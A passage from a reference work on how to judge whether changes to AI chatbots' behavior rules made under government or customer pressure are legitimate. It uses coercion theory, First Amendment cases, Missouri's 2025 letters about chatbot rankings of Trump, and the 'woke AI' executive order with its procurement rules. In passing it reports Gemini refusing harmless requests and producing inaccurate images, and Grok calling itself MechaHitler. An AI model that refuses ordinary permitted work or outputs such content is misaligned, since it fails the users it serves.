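An offer can be coercive too. Kiener describes David Zimmerman's argument that an offer coerces when the person making it has actively kept the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. A government would be doing much the same if it blocked a company's exports without good reason and then offered to lift the block in return for a friendlier chatbot.

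Blackmail is probably the closest parallel to official pressure. A blackmailer may threaten something he is entitled to do, such as reporting a crime, but he is wrong to tie it to an unrelated demand. Similarly, an attorney general can legitimately investigate a company, but he misuses that power if he offers to drop the investigation in exchange for kinder answers about his party from the company's AI.

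Some philosophers define coercion without requiring that it be wrong. They count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercion, although the officer is entitled to say it. This definition is more convenient for judging amendments, because an investigator can first describe what the official did and then ask whether he was entitled to do it. It also covers coercion by law, which is often justified.

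### Procedure and results

Political philosophers also disagree about whether a decision gets its legitimacy from how people made it or how well it turns out. John Rawls distinguished two relevant kinds of procedure. A criminal trial has a correct result, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but the trial can get it wrong. In a fair bet, no result is correct in advance, so any outcome is fair if the players followed the rules.

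A rule about medicine doses, like a trial, has a right answer, and that answer is still right if a company reaches it under improper pressure. A rule about how to describe a president is closer to a bet, where the result is fair if the procedure was, although some descriptions are simply false. Where reasonable people disagree about the result, they can judge it by little except how the company chose it. The origin of a change therefore matters more for political rules than for most safety rules.

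Neither the process behind a change nor the resulting rule is enough on its own to judge whether the change is legitimate. A company could consult widely, publish every draft and still adopt a rule that deceives users. It could also adopt an excellent rule under threat from a senator, but users would have no reason to expect the next threat to produce a good rule.

### What US courts treat as coercion

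American judges have been drawing similar distinctions in First Amendment cases for decades. These cases are useful because the judges had to work with the details of real letters, meetings and contracts. However, the First Amendment restricts only government, so it does not cover pressure from customers, owners or competitors, and a lawful demand can still produce an illegitimate change.

The Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission for encouraging morality in youth. The commission had no power to ban books, but it wrote to a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 times, listing titles it found objectionable, including *Peyton Place*. It thanked Silverstein for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterward to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped filling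 orders and collected unsold copies from shops, although the state's attorney general later conceded that several of the listed books were not obscene.

Rhode Island argued that it had only given advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court disagreed, because people "do not lightly disregard" thinly veiled threats of prosecution from public officers. It also let the publishers sue, partly because a distributor who loses a few titles has little financial reason to fight. A chatbot company may also have little reason to fight a government, since that could be expensive and softening one answer costs almost nothing, and the users who lose the answer may never find out.

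Sixty-one years later, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a private deal. The gun-rights group had accused Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, of using insurers to punish it. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's of London in February 2018 about technical violations common across their market, and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and later paid a $5 million fine over the NRA's insurance programs.

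The lower court had viewed Vullo's actions as legitimate enforcement and her letters as even-handed in tone. The justices unanimously vacated its judgment and sent the case back. They endorsed four factors as guides, none of them decisive: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. They added that offering to overlook violations in exchange for compliance can be as coercive as threatening to prosecute. Vullo could still criticize the NRA and pursue real violations, which the NRA's programs did involve, but she could not use her regulatory power to suppress its advocacy.

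The Supreme Court had to assume the complaint was true, so it never found that Vullo had done these things. The NRA gained little in practice. The encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* cites a report that the appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025.

People who sue over pressure on somebody else's rules have an even harder time. In the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six of the nine justices held that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction (an order to stop). The plaintiffs needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted their posts on it, and most of them could not. The platforms had their own incentives to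 moderate and had begun restricting some of this content before the officials' messages started.

The majority also considered policies that remain after the pressure ends. The plaintiffs argued that platforms were still removing posts under rules they had adopted because of the government. The Supreme Court replied that the platforms remained free to enforce their policies, "even those tainted by initial governmental coercion", so an order against the officials would probably change nothing. The ruling left open whether a platform should keep such a policy, because it addressed only what a court could do for the plaintiffs. A developer with a rule of doubtful origin has to decide for itself whether to keep it.

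Money raises a different problem, because a government that pays for something can usually decide what its money is used for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court allowed the government to stop federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, because the clinics could still do so outside the project with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc*, Roberts (2013) considered a law through which Congress funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS overseas, on the conditions that they not use the money to promote prostitution and that they adopt a policy opposing it.

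The Court struck down the second condition because, according to the summary printed in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013), a group could not profess the required belief when spending federal money and then contradict it "on its own time and dime". The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) took the case to mean that the government has wide latitude over the message inside a program it funds but may not control speech outside it. By analogy, an agency could choose how its own copy of a chatbot answers, but requiring the company to change everyone's copy or to profess the agency's opinion as its own would go further. The analogy is relevant to federal purchasing conditions, though buying a product is not quite the same as funding a program.

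All of this assumes that the government is interfering with somebody's speech, and it is uncertain how far a chatbot's answers count as speech. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court did not finally decide whether those laws were valid, but as Kosseff reports, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms get First Amendment protection to the extent that they "create expressive products". Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* interprets this as covering decisions to sort, rank and remove other people's content, but notes that the Court did not rule on algorithms that respond only to what users do.

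Justice Amy Coney Barrett discussed which algorithms the First Amendment protects in a separate opinion, excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. She wrote that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm is protected because it carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that only shows each user more of what he seems to like. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, she also left open whether moderation by AI is expressive. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, expects the protection to be narrow, mainly covering curation that enforces a platform's own guidelines.

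*Moody* was about posts that users wrote, so its reasoning may not apply to text that a model generates. If it does, a written spec would probably help the developer, because an answer that follows from a rule people at the company wrote resembles Barrett's protected algorithm. It is harder to call an answer the company's speech if it emerged from training and nobody at the company intended it or knew about it.

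### The five tests

The theory and the cases suggest five questions to ask about an amendment made under pressure. The list is this reference's own synthesis, and no court or regulator has adopted it as a set.

| Test | Question | What counts against the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Did the presser persuade, make an offer, threaten or command? | A threat, or an offer to lift a burden that the presser had no right to impose |
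| Authority | Was the presser entitled to decide this, and did he use that power lawfully? | A power given for one purpose and used for another |
| Reasons | Would the change stand without the pressure? | The developer cannot defend it from its own published principles |
| Openness | Did the developer disclose both the pressure and the change? | Users learn of only one, or neither |
| Reach | Does the change bind only those over whom the presser has a claim? | One customer or one state changes the answers everyone gets |

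**Means.** The investigator should ask what the developer would reasonably have expected to happen if it refused, and whether whoever applied the pressure was responsible for that. This is more useful than judging the wording, since Rhode Island's commission wrote politely, and so did Vullo in her public letters. A customer who takes his business elsewhere is usually withdrawing something he never owed, but a regulator who reopens a closed case is doing more than that.

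A command is the most forceful of the four means, but it can be less troubling than a veiled threat because the company can challenge a published law in court.

**Authority.** This test has two parts because an official can pass one and fail the other. Vullo could enforce insurance law, but she had no authority to decide which advocacy groups deserved insurance. A legislature might be entitled to settle a question and still do it in a way the constitution forbids. Private parties that apply pressure need authority too, though a more limited kind. A hospital that buys a chatbot can decide how it talks to the hospital's patients, but not what the same model tells students elsewhere.

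**Reasons.** An amendment passes if the developer could justify it to a user who had never heard of the demand, and would keep it if the demand went away. An amendment can meet the first condition but not the second, since a company might have a good argument for a rule and still drop it once the minister who demanded it resigned. What the company does after the pressure ends is therefore good evidence. In *Murthy*, the platforms kept enforcing their policies on COVID-19 misinformation while the government was winding down its own pandemic measures, which suggests that they had reasons of their own. This evidence is not conclusive, since companies also keep old rules out of habit or because they fear that the pressure will return.

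**Openness.** This test requires a company to disclose both what it changed and who asked for the change. A company that publishes the new text but hides who asked for it has misled the people who read the announcement. A company also fails the test if it complains publicly about a threat but does not say what it changed in response. Some delay is reasonable if, for example, publishing at once would expose a security flaw before engineers have fixed it.

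**Reach.** This test is modeled on the funding cases. A state can make rules for its own agencies and, within limits, for companies doing business there. If the developer responds by amending its global spec, the new rule also applies to people who never elected that state's officials. Developers may find one worldwide rule cheaper, so a demand with a narrow legal basis can easily have wide effects, and a change can fail this test even when nobody intended it to.

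### When the tests conflict

An amendment that fails the tests of both means and authority is illegitimate, however well it does on the other tests, because someone has improperly used power to control what a model tells people. Neither a good rule nor openness about the pressure excuses that, although a threat made in public is easier to resist than one made in private.

Reasons then help the company decide what to do about the rule. Suppose an official with no power over AI threatens a company's unrelated broadcasting license unless its chatbot stops encouraging users to starve themselves, and the company adopts a rule against it. The threat is wrong, but the rule is right, and withdrawing it to make a point about the official would hurt vulnerable users. The company should keep the rule, disclose the threat and put the rule through its ordinary review once it can do so freely.

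Under contract law, someone who signed under duress can usually cancel the contract, but he is bound by it if he confirms it after the danger has passed. Similarly, a developer can reconsider a coerced amendment when it is truly free to reject it, and publish the outcome. That would restore much of the amendment's legitimacy, but the review isn't genuine if the official who applied the pressure still controls the developer's license.

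If a legislature with authority over the subject passes a valid law, the company's compliance is legitimate even if its staff think the rule is unwise and would drop it if the law didn't require it. Their disagreement then matters mainly for honesty, because the company should present the rule as a legal requirement and not as its own belief. If possible, it should also apply the rule only where the law applies.

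If a change fails only the reach test, the obvious remedy is to narrow it. For example, if a bank wants its assistant to avoid all discussion of interest rates, the developer can put that rule in the bank's system prompt instead of the spec. If a change fails only the openness test, disclosure may be enough. Until that happens, outsiders should be suspicious, because they cannot properly apply the other four tests to pressure they do not know about.

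Persuasion can also lead to bad rules. A popular columnist might openly convince a developer, without any threat, to make its model less candid about medical risks. That change would be a mistake but not a coerced one, so critics should object to its content.

Sometimes the evidence won't show whether a threat caused an amendment. The tests can then support only a conditional judgment that the amendment would be illegitimate if the threat caused it. That judgment is still useful because it identifies the missing fact that would settle the matter.

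### Missouri's demands over rankings of Trump

In the summer of 2025 a conservative nonprofit asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey (2025), then the attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Microsoft about the results on July 9. He said that three chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had ranked Donald Trump last and that one had refused to answer. The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism* reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI received letters too. By Bailey's own count, at least one of the four companies apparently had a chatbot that did not rank Trump last.

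Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" with four requests and did not order anyone to change an answer. Two were questions about whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice. The other two were for documents, one about any suppression of inputs to produce a "deliberately curated response" and the other about the training data, weighting and design behind Trump's low ranking. He asked any company that expected to need more than 30 days to contact his office.

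The letter therefore demanded information, while the tests apply to rule changes. Suppose, then, that one of the companies responded by quietly instructing its chatbot not to rank presidents on antisemitism.

Judged by the means Bailey used, this looks like a threat. He told Microsoft that its conduct fell "squarely within my authority" under the state's consumer-protection law and suggested that its answers might cost it immunity under federal law. The word "voluntary" does not change that, just as the commission's thanks for Silverstein's cooperation did not change the threat to him. Bailey's threat is weaker than the one alleged against Vullo, who could fine the insurers and offered them a specific bargain. A state attorney general also cannot take away a federal immunity. But he can sue, and even answering a request for every relevant document about how a company built its model would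 be expensive.

Bailey's best argument falls under the authority test. Reason quotes his office as seeking information on whether the companies had trained their chatbots to distort history "while advertising themselves to be neutral". Such an inquiry could be proper, because a company that advertises unbiased answers while secretly training its model to disfavor a politician may be deceiving its customers, and pursuing that kind of deception is part of an attorney general's job.

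Bailey's letter does not fit this purpose well. He quoted no Microsoft advertisement that the ranking contradicted. He relied on one question, which asked for a ranking from best to worst, and such a ranking is a judgment even if it draws on facts. In Trump's favor, Bailey cited the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and Trump's Jewish relatives. The chatbots, according to The Forward's headline, cited the word "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Somebody could accept all of these facts and still rank the presidents either way.

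For *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Platformer asked two First Amendment scholars about the legal question. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not let him threaten an investigation to change how a company's product ranks the president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford found the claim of fraud ridiculous. Platformer also pointed out that Bailey had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, objecting to very similar pressure from federal officials, and that he had not written to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had recently called itself MechaHitler. His choice of targets makes it harder to believe that antisemitism or consumer protection was his main concern. Judging by the letter, Bailey used a real legal power for a purpose it does not cover.

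The companies' position in court is a little awkward, because defending against the deception claim can weaken their speech claim, and vice versa. If a company says it has a written policy on political rankings, it can argue that the answers express its editorial choices, but Bailey can then compare that policy with its advertising. Saying it has no such policy makes the company safer from the deception charge, but may make it harder to call the ranking its own speech.

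Whether the imagined amendment passes the reasons test depends on its wording. A developer could reasonably tell its model not to give one-line rankings of politicians on contested moral qualities, and to set out their records instead. If that rule covered presidents, governors and foreign leaders of every party, it would make sense to a user who knew nothing about the Missouri letter. If it covered only US presidents and only antisemitism, the letter would be the better explanation. An instruction to move Trump up the list would be worse still, since none of these companies has published a principle that calls for it. Refusing to rank the presidents may not have satisfied Bailey either, since his complaints included the chatbot that declined to answer.

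Whether a change passed the openness test would depend on the company. Bailey made his side public with a press release, which is more than most officials do when they pressure companies informally. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. A company that changed its rules without saying so would fail, because users could read about the threat but would not know that the company had given in. It could pass by publishing the new instruction and saying that the letter prompted it.

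The amendment would also fail the test of reach, because Bailey acts for people in Missouri, while an instruction in a chatbot's system prompt would normally apply to users in every state and in other countries. Limiting the instruction to Missouri would only reduce the problem, since his authority over deceptive advertising there does not extend to deciding what residents may read about a president.

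So a rule protecting Trump would be illegitimate if the company adopted it because of the letter. The broader rule on political rankings is harder to judge. If the letter caused it, the rule would be tainted at first, and users would have little reason to accept it until the company had reconsidered it freely and openly. If an old draft showed that the company had already decided on the rule for its own reasons, the letter would have affected only the timing.

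The law would probably have supported the companies if they had refused. Douek worried that this may not matter when companies find it easier to appease an official than to resist him. She also noted that such letters can succeed without a lawsuit, because the documents may contain embarrassing messages that an official can publish to shame the company into changing its policies. An amendment made after such exposure would still result partly from the original threat, though the company could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it.

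## The United States order on "woke AI" and federal purchasing

Two weeks after Missouri's attorney general wrote to Microsoft about its chatbot's ranking of presidents, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. The order relies on the government's purchasing power instead of an investigation. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, together called the Unbiased AI Principles. An executive order directs agencies, not private companies, so this one affects AI developers through their contracts.

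### The incidents behind the order

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings, the Pope and America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

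Trump named no company, but the first incident matches Google's Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked for pictures of America's founders or of German soldiers in the Second World War got racially varied groups. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people and explained the failure within days. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

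Google's explanation partly supports Trump's. People at Google chose to vary the figures in the pictures, and users could not see that choice. But Trump wrote that the developer had trained the model to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, while Google described the inaccurate pictures as a mistake. The difference matters because the neutrality principle depends on what a developer intended.

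### What the two principles require

The truth-seeking requirement applies to a model's answers, and a developer can violate it unintentionally. The model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user's prompt called for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

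A developer therefore breaks the second part only if it deliberately inserted a judgment and hid it from users. For example, one company's model might unintentionally write better essays for Democratic policies than for Republican ones because of its training text. Another company might secretly instruct its model to speak well of tariffs, but with so slight an effect that paired prompts barely detect it. Although the first model is more slanted, only the second company has broken the rule, and it could comply by deleting the instruction or, apparently, by showing it to users.

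The first part is less clear because an official could call a slanted answer manipulation, but the rest of the order gives that reading little support. Agencies must buy models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which concerns how a company made the model, and the order sets no score the model must reach. Vendors may also meet the duty to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. This option would make little sense if the order prohibited measured slant, because disclosing a model's slant does not reduce it.

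The order's definition of DEI is a bigger problem for the claim that the order is neutral. The definition includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which people of any party could object to, but it also includes "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order names no conservative dogma alongside these. "Incorporation" is also vague, since a model might incorporate a concept by assuming it is true or merely by explaining it to a student.

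New contracts must allow the agency to charge a vendor for the cost of taking its model out of service if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance. The vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.

### The budget office's guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, issued its guidance as memorandum M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) repeated both principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI" without giving a reason. The omission does not change the order, but contracts that copy the memo's wording will be more even-handed.

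Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, risks and test results
- materials that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A large developer has most of these already, and none of them requires it to reveal a system prompt. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for enhanced disclosure. This may cover system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, training that affects factual accuracy, and the results of bias evaluations, for which Vought gives the example of testing with pairs of political prompts. If a reseller has added its own prompts or filters to someone else's model, the agency can also ask about those.

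Enhanced disclosure can also include any changes a vendor made to comply with regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". The obvious target is the European Union, but the phrase literally covers California and Colorado too. Vendors may still make such changes, but an agency can use the disclosures to compare bids if its solicitation lists them as an evaluation factor. Adjusting a model for a European law might therefore count against a company.

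Vought also told agencies to treat the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly made a material false statement to get paid. A vendor that lied about having a hidden political instruction could therefore owe those damages as well as lose the contract.

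The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It also exempts models under free, open-source licenses and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Its mandatory rules cover language models but not image generators, even though pictures of Vikings feature prominently in the order. For image generators, agencies should follow the guidance on documentation where practicable.

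Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), which covers the memo for its contracting officers, came out almost two months after the deadline. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date. Terms in contracts signed before the memo expires would presumably stay in force.

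### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government, so its standard contract language affects many agencies. The GSA published a first draft of an AI clause on March 6, 2026.

That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond the order. It gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Suppose a developer's usage policy prohibits mass surveillance and an agency asks the model to compile profiles of people who attended a protest. If the request was lawful, the model could not have refused because of that policy. The vendor would not have had to retrain the model, but it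 would have had to remove such refusals by changing prompts, filters and settings.

Executive Order 14319 contains no such ban. The closest precedent is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 instruction to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts, which was at issue in the department's dispute with Anthropic.

The March draft was also stricter than the order on neutrality. It named DEI as a prohibited dogma and omitted the exception for judgments that users had asked for or could readily see. A company that openly published a partisan instruction could have complied with the order and still violated the draft clause. The draft would also have let the government test the system at any time, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose.

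GSA published a second draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, compared the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. They reported that the second draft dropped the license for any lawful purpose, the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI, but made the neutrality duty stricter. The March draft required a vendor to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, while the June draft required the vendor to ensure it. The June draft also listed ways of introducing bias, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

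A vendor probably could not guarantee this, since there is no agreed way to measure political neutrality. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts.

GSA issued the current version on September 28. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that it removes the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles. Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), this single obligation replaces the whole earlier framework, including the requirement that a model be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool".

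| | March draft | June draft | Version mandatory from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological neutrality | Required, with DEI named | Required, without naming DEI | Dropped as an express duty |
| Vendor's duty | Make commercial efforts | Ensure compliance | Make reasonable efforts on accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | At any time, with benchmarks revealed if used against the vendor | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
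| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set in advance | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The cap makes the financial risk easier to judge. If an agency ended a $4 million order for breach of contract and spent $1.5 million removing the model, the vendor would owe at most $1 million.

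The clause no longer lists the principles, but a vendor must still provide documents and testing methods related to them on request, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause also still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. They must also disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

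GSA used a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that takes effect without formal rulemaking. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), dated November 17, reports that GSA also plans to add the clause to its large schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. It describes the rulemaking as a separate process, so the wording could change again.

M-26-04 still requires contract terms on both principles, including neutrality, but GSA's clause no longer spells them out. An agency that uses the clause may have to add its own neutrality terms.

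### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a memo with templates for such terms one day after GSA's clause became mandatory. The memo came from the office responsible for defense contracting policy, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relies on Harper's report, dates the memo October 20 and describes three attachments. One helps officials decide how much transparency a purchase needs, another sets out what bidders must submit, and the last contains the contract terms.

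According to MeriTalk, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to the department's written notice of an apparent violation. John Tenaglia, the official who wrote the memo, said compliance with the order and OMB's guidance is mandatory, but he allowed each part of the department to tailor the language to a purchase's complexity and risk.

The notice procedure starts from an output, although the neutrality principle is mostly about intent. Suppose an analyst asks the model about recruitment and objects to a paragraph on unconscious bias. The contractor could reply that the paragraph summarizes published research and that no instruction produced it. That would be a good answer under the order, but an engineer may need several days to establish it, and it might not resolve the complaint. The contractor could instead add a line to the department's system prompt telling the model to avoid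 the subject. The three-week deadline leaves ample time for that but far too little for most retraining, so it favors quick changes to prompts.

Hegseth's January memo, a strategy for military AI (Department of War, 2026), had set a different standard. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes its demand for benchmarks of "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for purchases. A benchmark measures a model's answers, regardless of what the developer intended. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, criticizes the department for giving such weight to a criterion it had not defined.

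Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports similar concerns that officials could apply the new templates' broad language unevenly, which could deter smaller contractors.

As of mid-November 2026, there seems to be no public case of an agency terminating a contract for breaching the principles, and no reported lawsuit against the order itself. This is weak evidence that the order has had no effect, because the GSA clause and the Pentagon templates were only weeks old and agencies do not usually publish the warnings they send to contractors. The order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a vendor would have to sue under its contract or some other law.

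### Whether developers changed their rules

Nobody has publicly shown that the order caused a particular change to a developer's behavior specification or system prompt. The dates are consistent with some influence, but they do not establish it.

Vendors had a reason to please the government. In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its purchasing schedule for federal agencies. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* quotes Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, as saying the agency was focused on models with "freedom from ideological bias". But GSA approved the products before OMB had explained what compliance meant, and the announcement did not mention any company changing its rules. GSA approved Google's product even though the order's first example of ideological bias apparently came from it.

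OpenAI and Anthropic published their political evaluations in the autumn of 2025, after the order and before the memo. The order may have influenced them, but Anthropic says its work on even-handedness began earlier, and OpenAI had already revised its spec's treatment of controversial topics in February. Anthropic described its paired-prompt method in November, and in December Vought listed testing with prompt pairs among the evidence an agency could request. He may have taken the idea from the companies, though researchers had used similar methods for years.

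The Pentagon memo probably did not prompt the Model Spec revision that OpenAI published nine days later, on October 29, 2026. The revision kept objectivity as a firm default from the earlier version, and nine days would have been very little time for such a large reorganization.

Vendors' public statements during the GSA consultation were mostly about data and liability. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Neither statement was about changing how a model answers political questions.

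The best-documented change is to the government's own contract clause. GSA removed the ban on refusals, the reference to DEI and finally the neutrality duty after two rounds of comments from industry and civil society. A spokesperson said the revised clause reflected those comments.

The order could affect a model without the public knowing. The best evidence would be the system prompts that vendors disclose to agencies, which an outsider could compare with the prompts for ordinary customers. Journalists can request the disclosed prompts under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets.

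### Arguments for and against the order

Supporters can argue that the government is spending public money, and that an agency using a chatbot to summarize history or answer citizens' questions needs accurate answers. On this view, a model that gets a historical figure's race wrong is defective, whatever its developer intended. Agencies already set security and accessibility standards for software, so they should be able to ask for accuracy too.

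Critics mostly accept this. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that the government should evaluate models for bias. She objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" in GSA's clause because people disagree about what is ideological. One official might see a description of climate change or the 2020 election as fact, and another might see it as propaganda. A vendor could answer with evidence if the clause required accuracy, but under a ban on ideology it may have to guess what the official believes.

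Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" when GSA removed the principles from most of the clause. She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Supporters of the order could reply that it already asks OMB to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive. GSA itself chose the strict June wording, which required vendors to ensure neutrality, and later dropped it.

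The strongest argument for the order is that a federal employee who asks a chatbot for a policy summary cannot know whether its developer secretly told it to favor one side. The order lets developers encode such judgments but expects them to say so, which is less intrusive than prescribing the right answer on immigration or abortion. The order would apply equally to an owner who secretly made his company's model praise his own party.

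That argument would be more convincing if the disclosures reliably reached users. The order's exception is for judgments that the end user can readily find, but under the memo, vendors mainly give documents to the agency buying the model. An official might read the system prompt in a contract file while the employee using the chatbot never sees it. An agency could easily fix this by putting a link to the prompt beside the chat window.

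Critics also object that a rule against ideology should not single out one side's ideas. The later OMB and GSA documents are better than the order on this point because both dropped the reference to DEI. But the Pentagon templates still implement the order, and Hegseth said in his memo that DEI had no place in the department. A contractor deciding which answers are likely to cause trouble would reasonably worry more about a paragraph on systemic racism than about one on the dangers of socialism.

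Government buying can also change products for other customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services and that its conditions can affect how companies develop products. But the firm considers the memo relatively limited, because it requires information and does not ban buying any particular model.

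### Applying the five tests

The order sets requirements for vendors, so the tests apply to any change a developer makes to its written rules because of the order. The results differ depending on whether the change affects only the government's own chatbots or all users.

For a new contract, the government is offering published terms that a company can decline. Adding those terms to an existing contract is closer to a threat, because Vought told agencies to do so before extending an agreement that the vendor may have expected to continue. The option to extend normally belongs to the government, though, so the vendor is not entitled to the extra years. The government's right to suspend a model at any time is less worrying as a written term than as something an official could mention in a phone call. Such a call would be jawboning, and the fact that the order is public would not excuse it.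 Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the current clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to force a vendor's hand.

The president can direct how agencies buy software, and the cases on government funding suggest that the government has wide latitude over the message inside its own programs. It is less clear whether the order is only meant to affect what agencies buy. Trump began it with how Americans "of all ages" learn and consume information, and most of them will never use a federal agency's chatbot. He also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private marketplace. Officials who respect that limit are using the purchasing power only to buy software, but if they use contracts to change what the public reads, they have the same problem as Missouri's attorney general.

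Developers could easily justify a rule requiring accuracy and candor about uncertainty to users who had never heard of the order. OpenAI's spec already contained a commitment to objectivity. Developers probably could not justify an instruction to avoid discussing unconscious bias in the same way. They could defend telling a model to explain that researchers dispute how well tests of unconscious bias predict behavior, but they would need a reason besides the contract to keep the subject out of its answers altogether.

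The government's role is unusually visible because the order, the memo and GSA's drafts are public, but the vendors' role is much less so. No document described here requires a developer to tell the public that it changed a model to satisfy a federal agency, and the March draft would have kept vendors' confidential documents confidential unless a law required their release. Vendors do have to tell the US government about changes they made for foreign governments. It evidently considers the source of such changes worth knowing, and users in other countries could reasonably want the same information about changes made for the US government.

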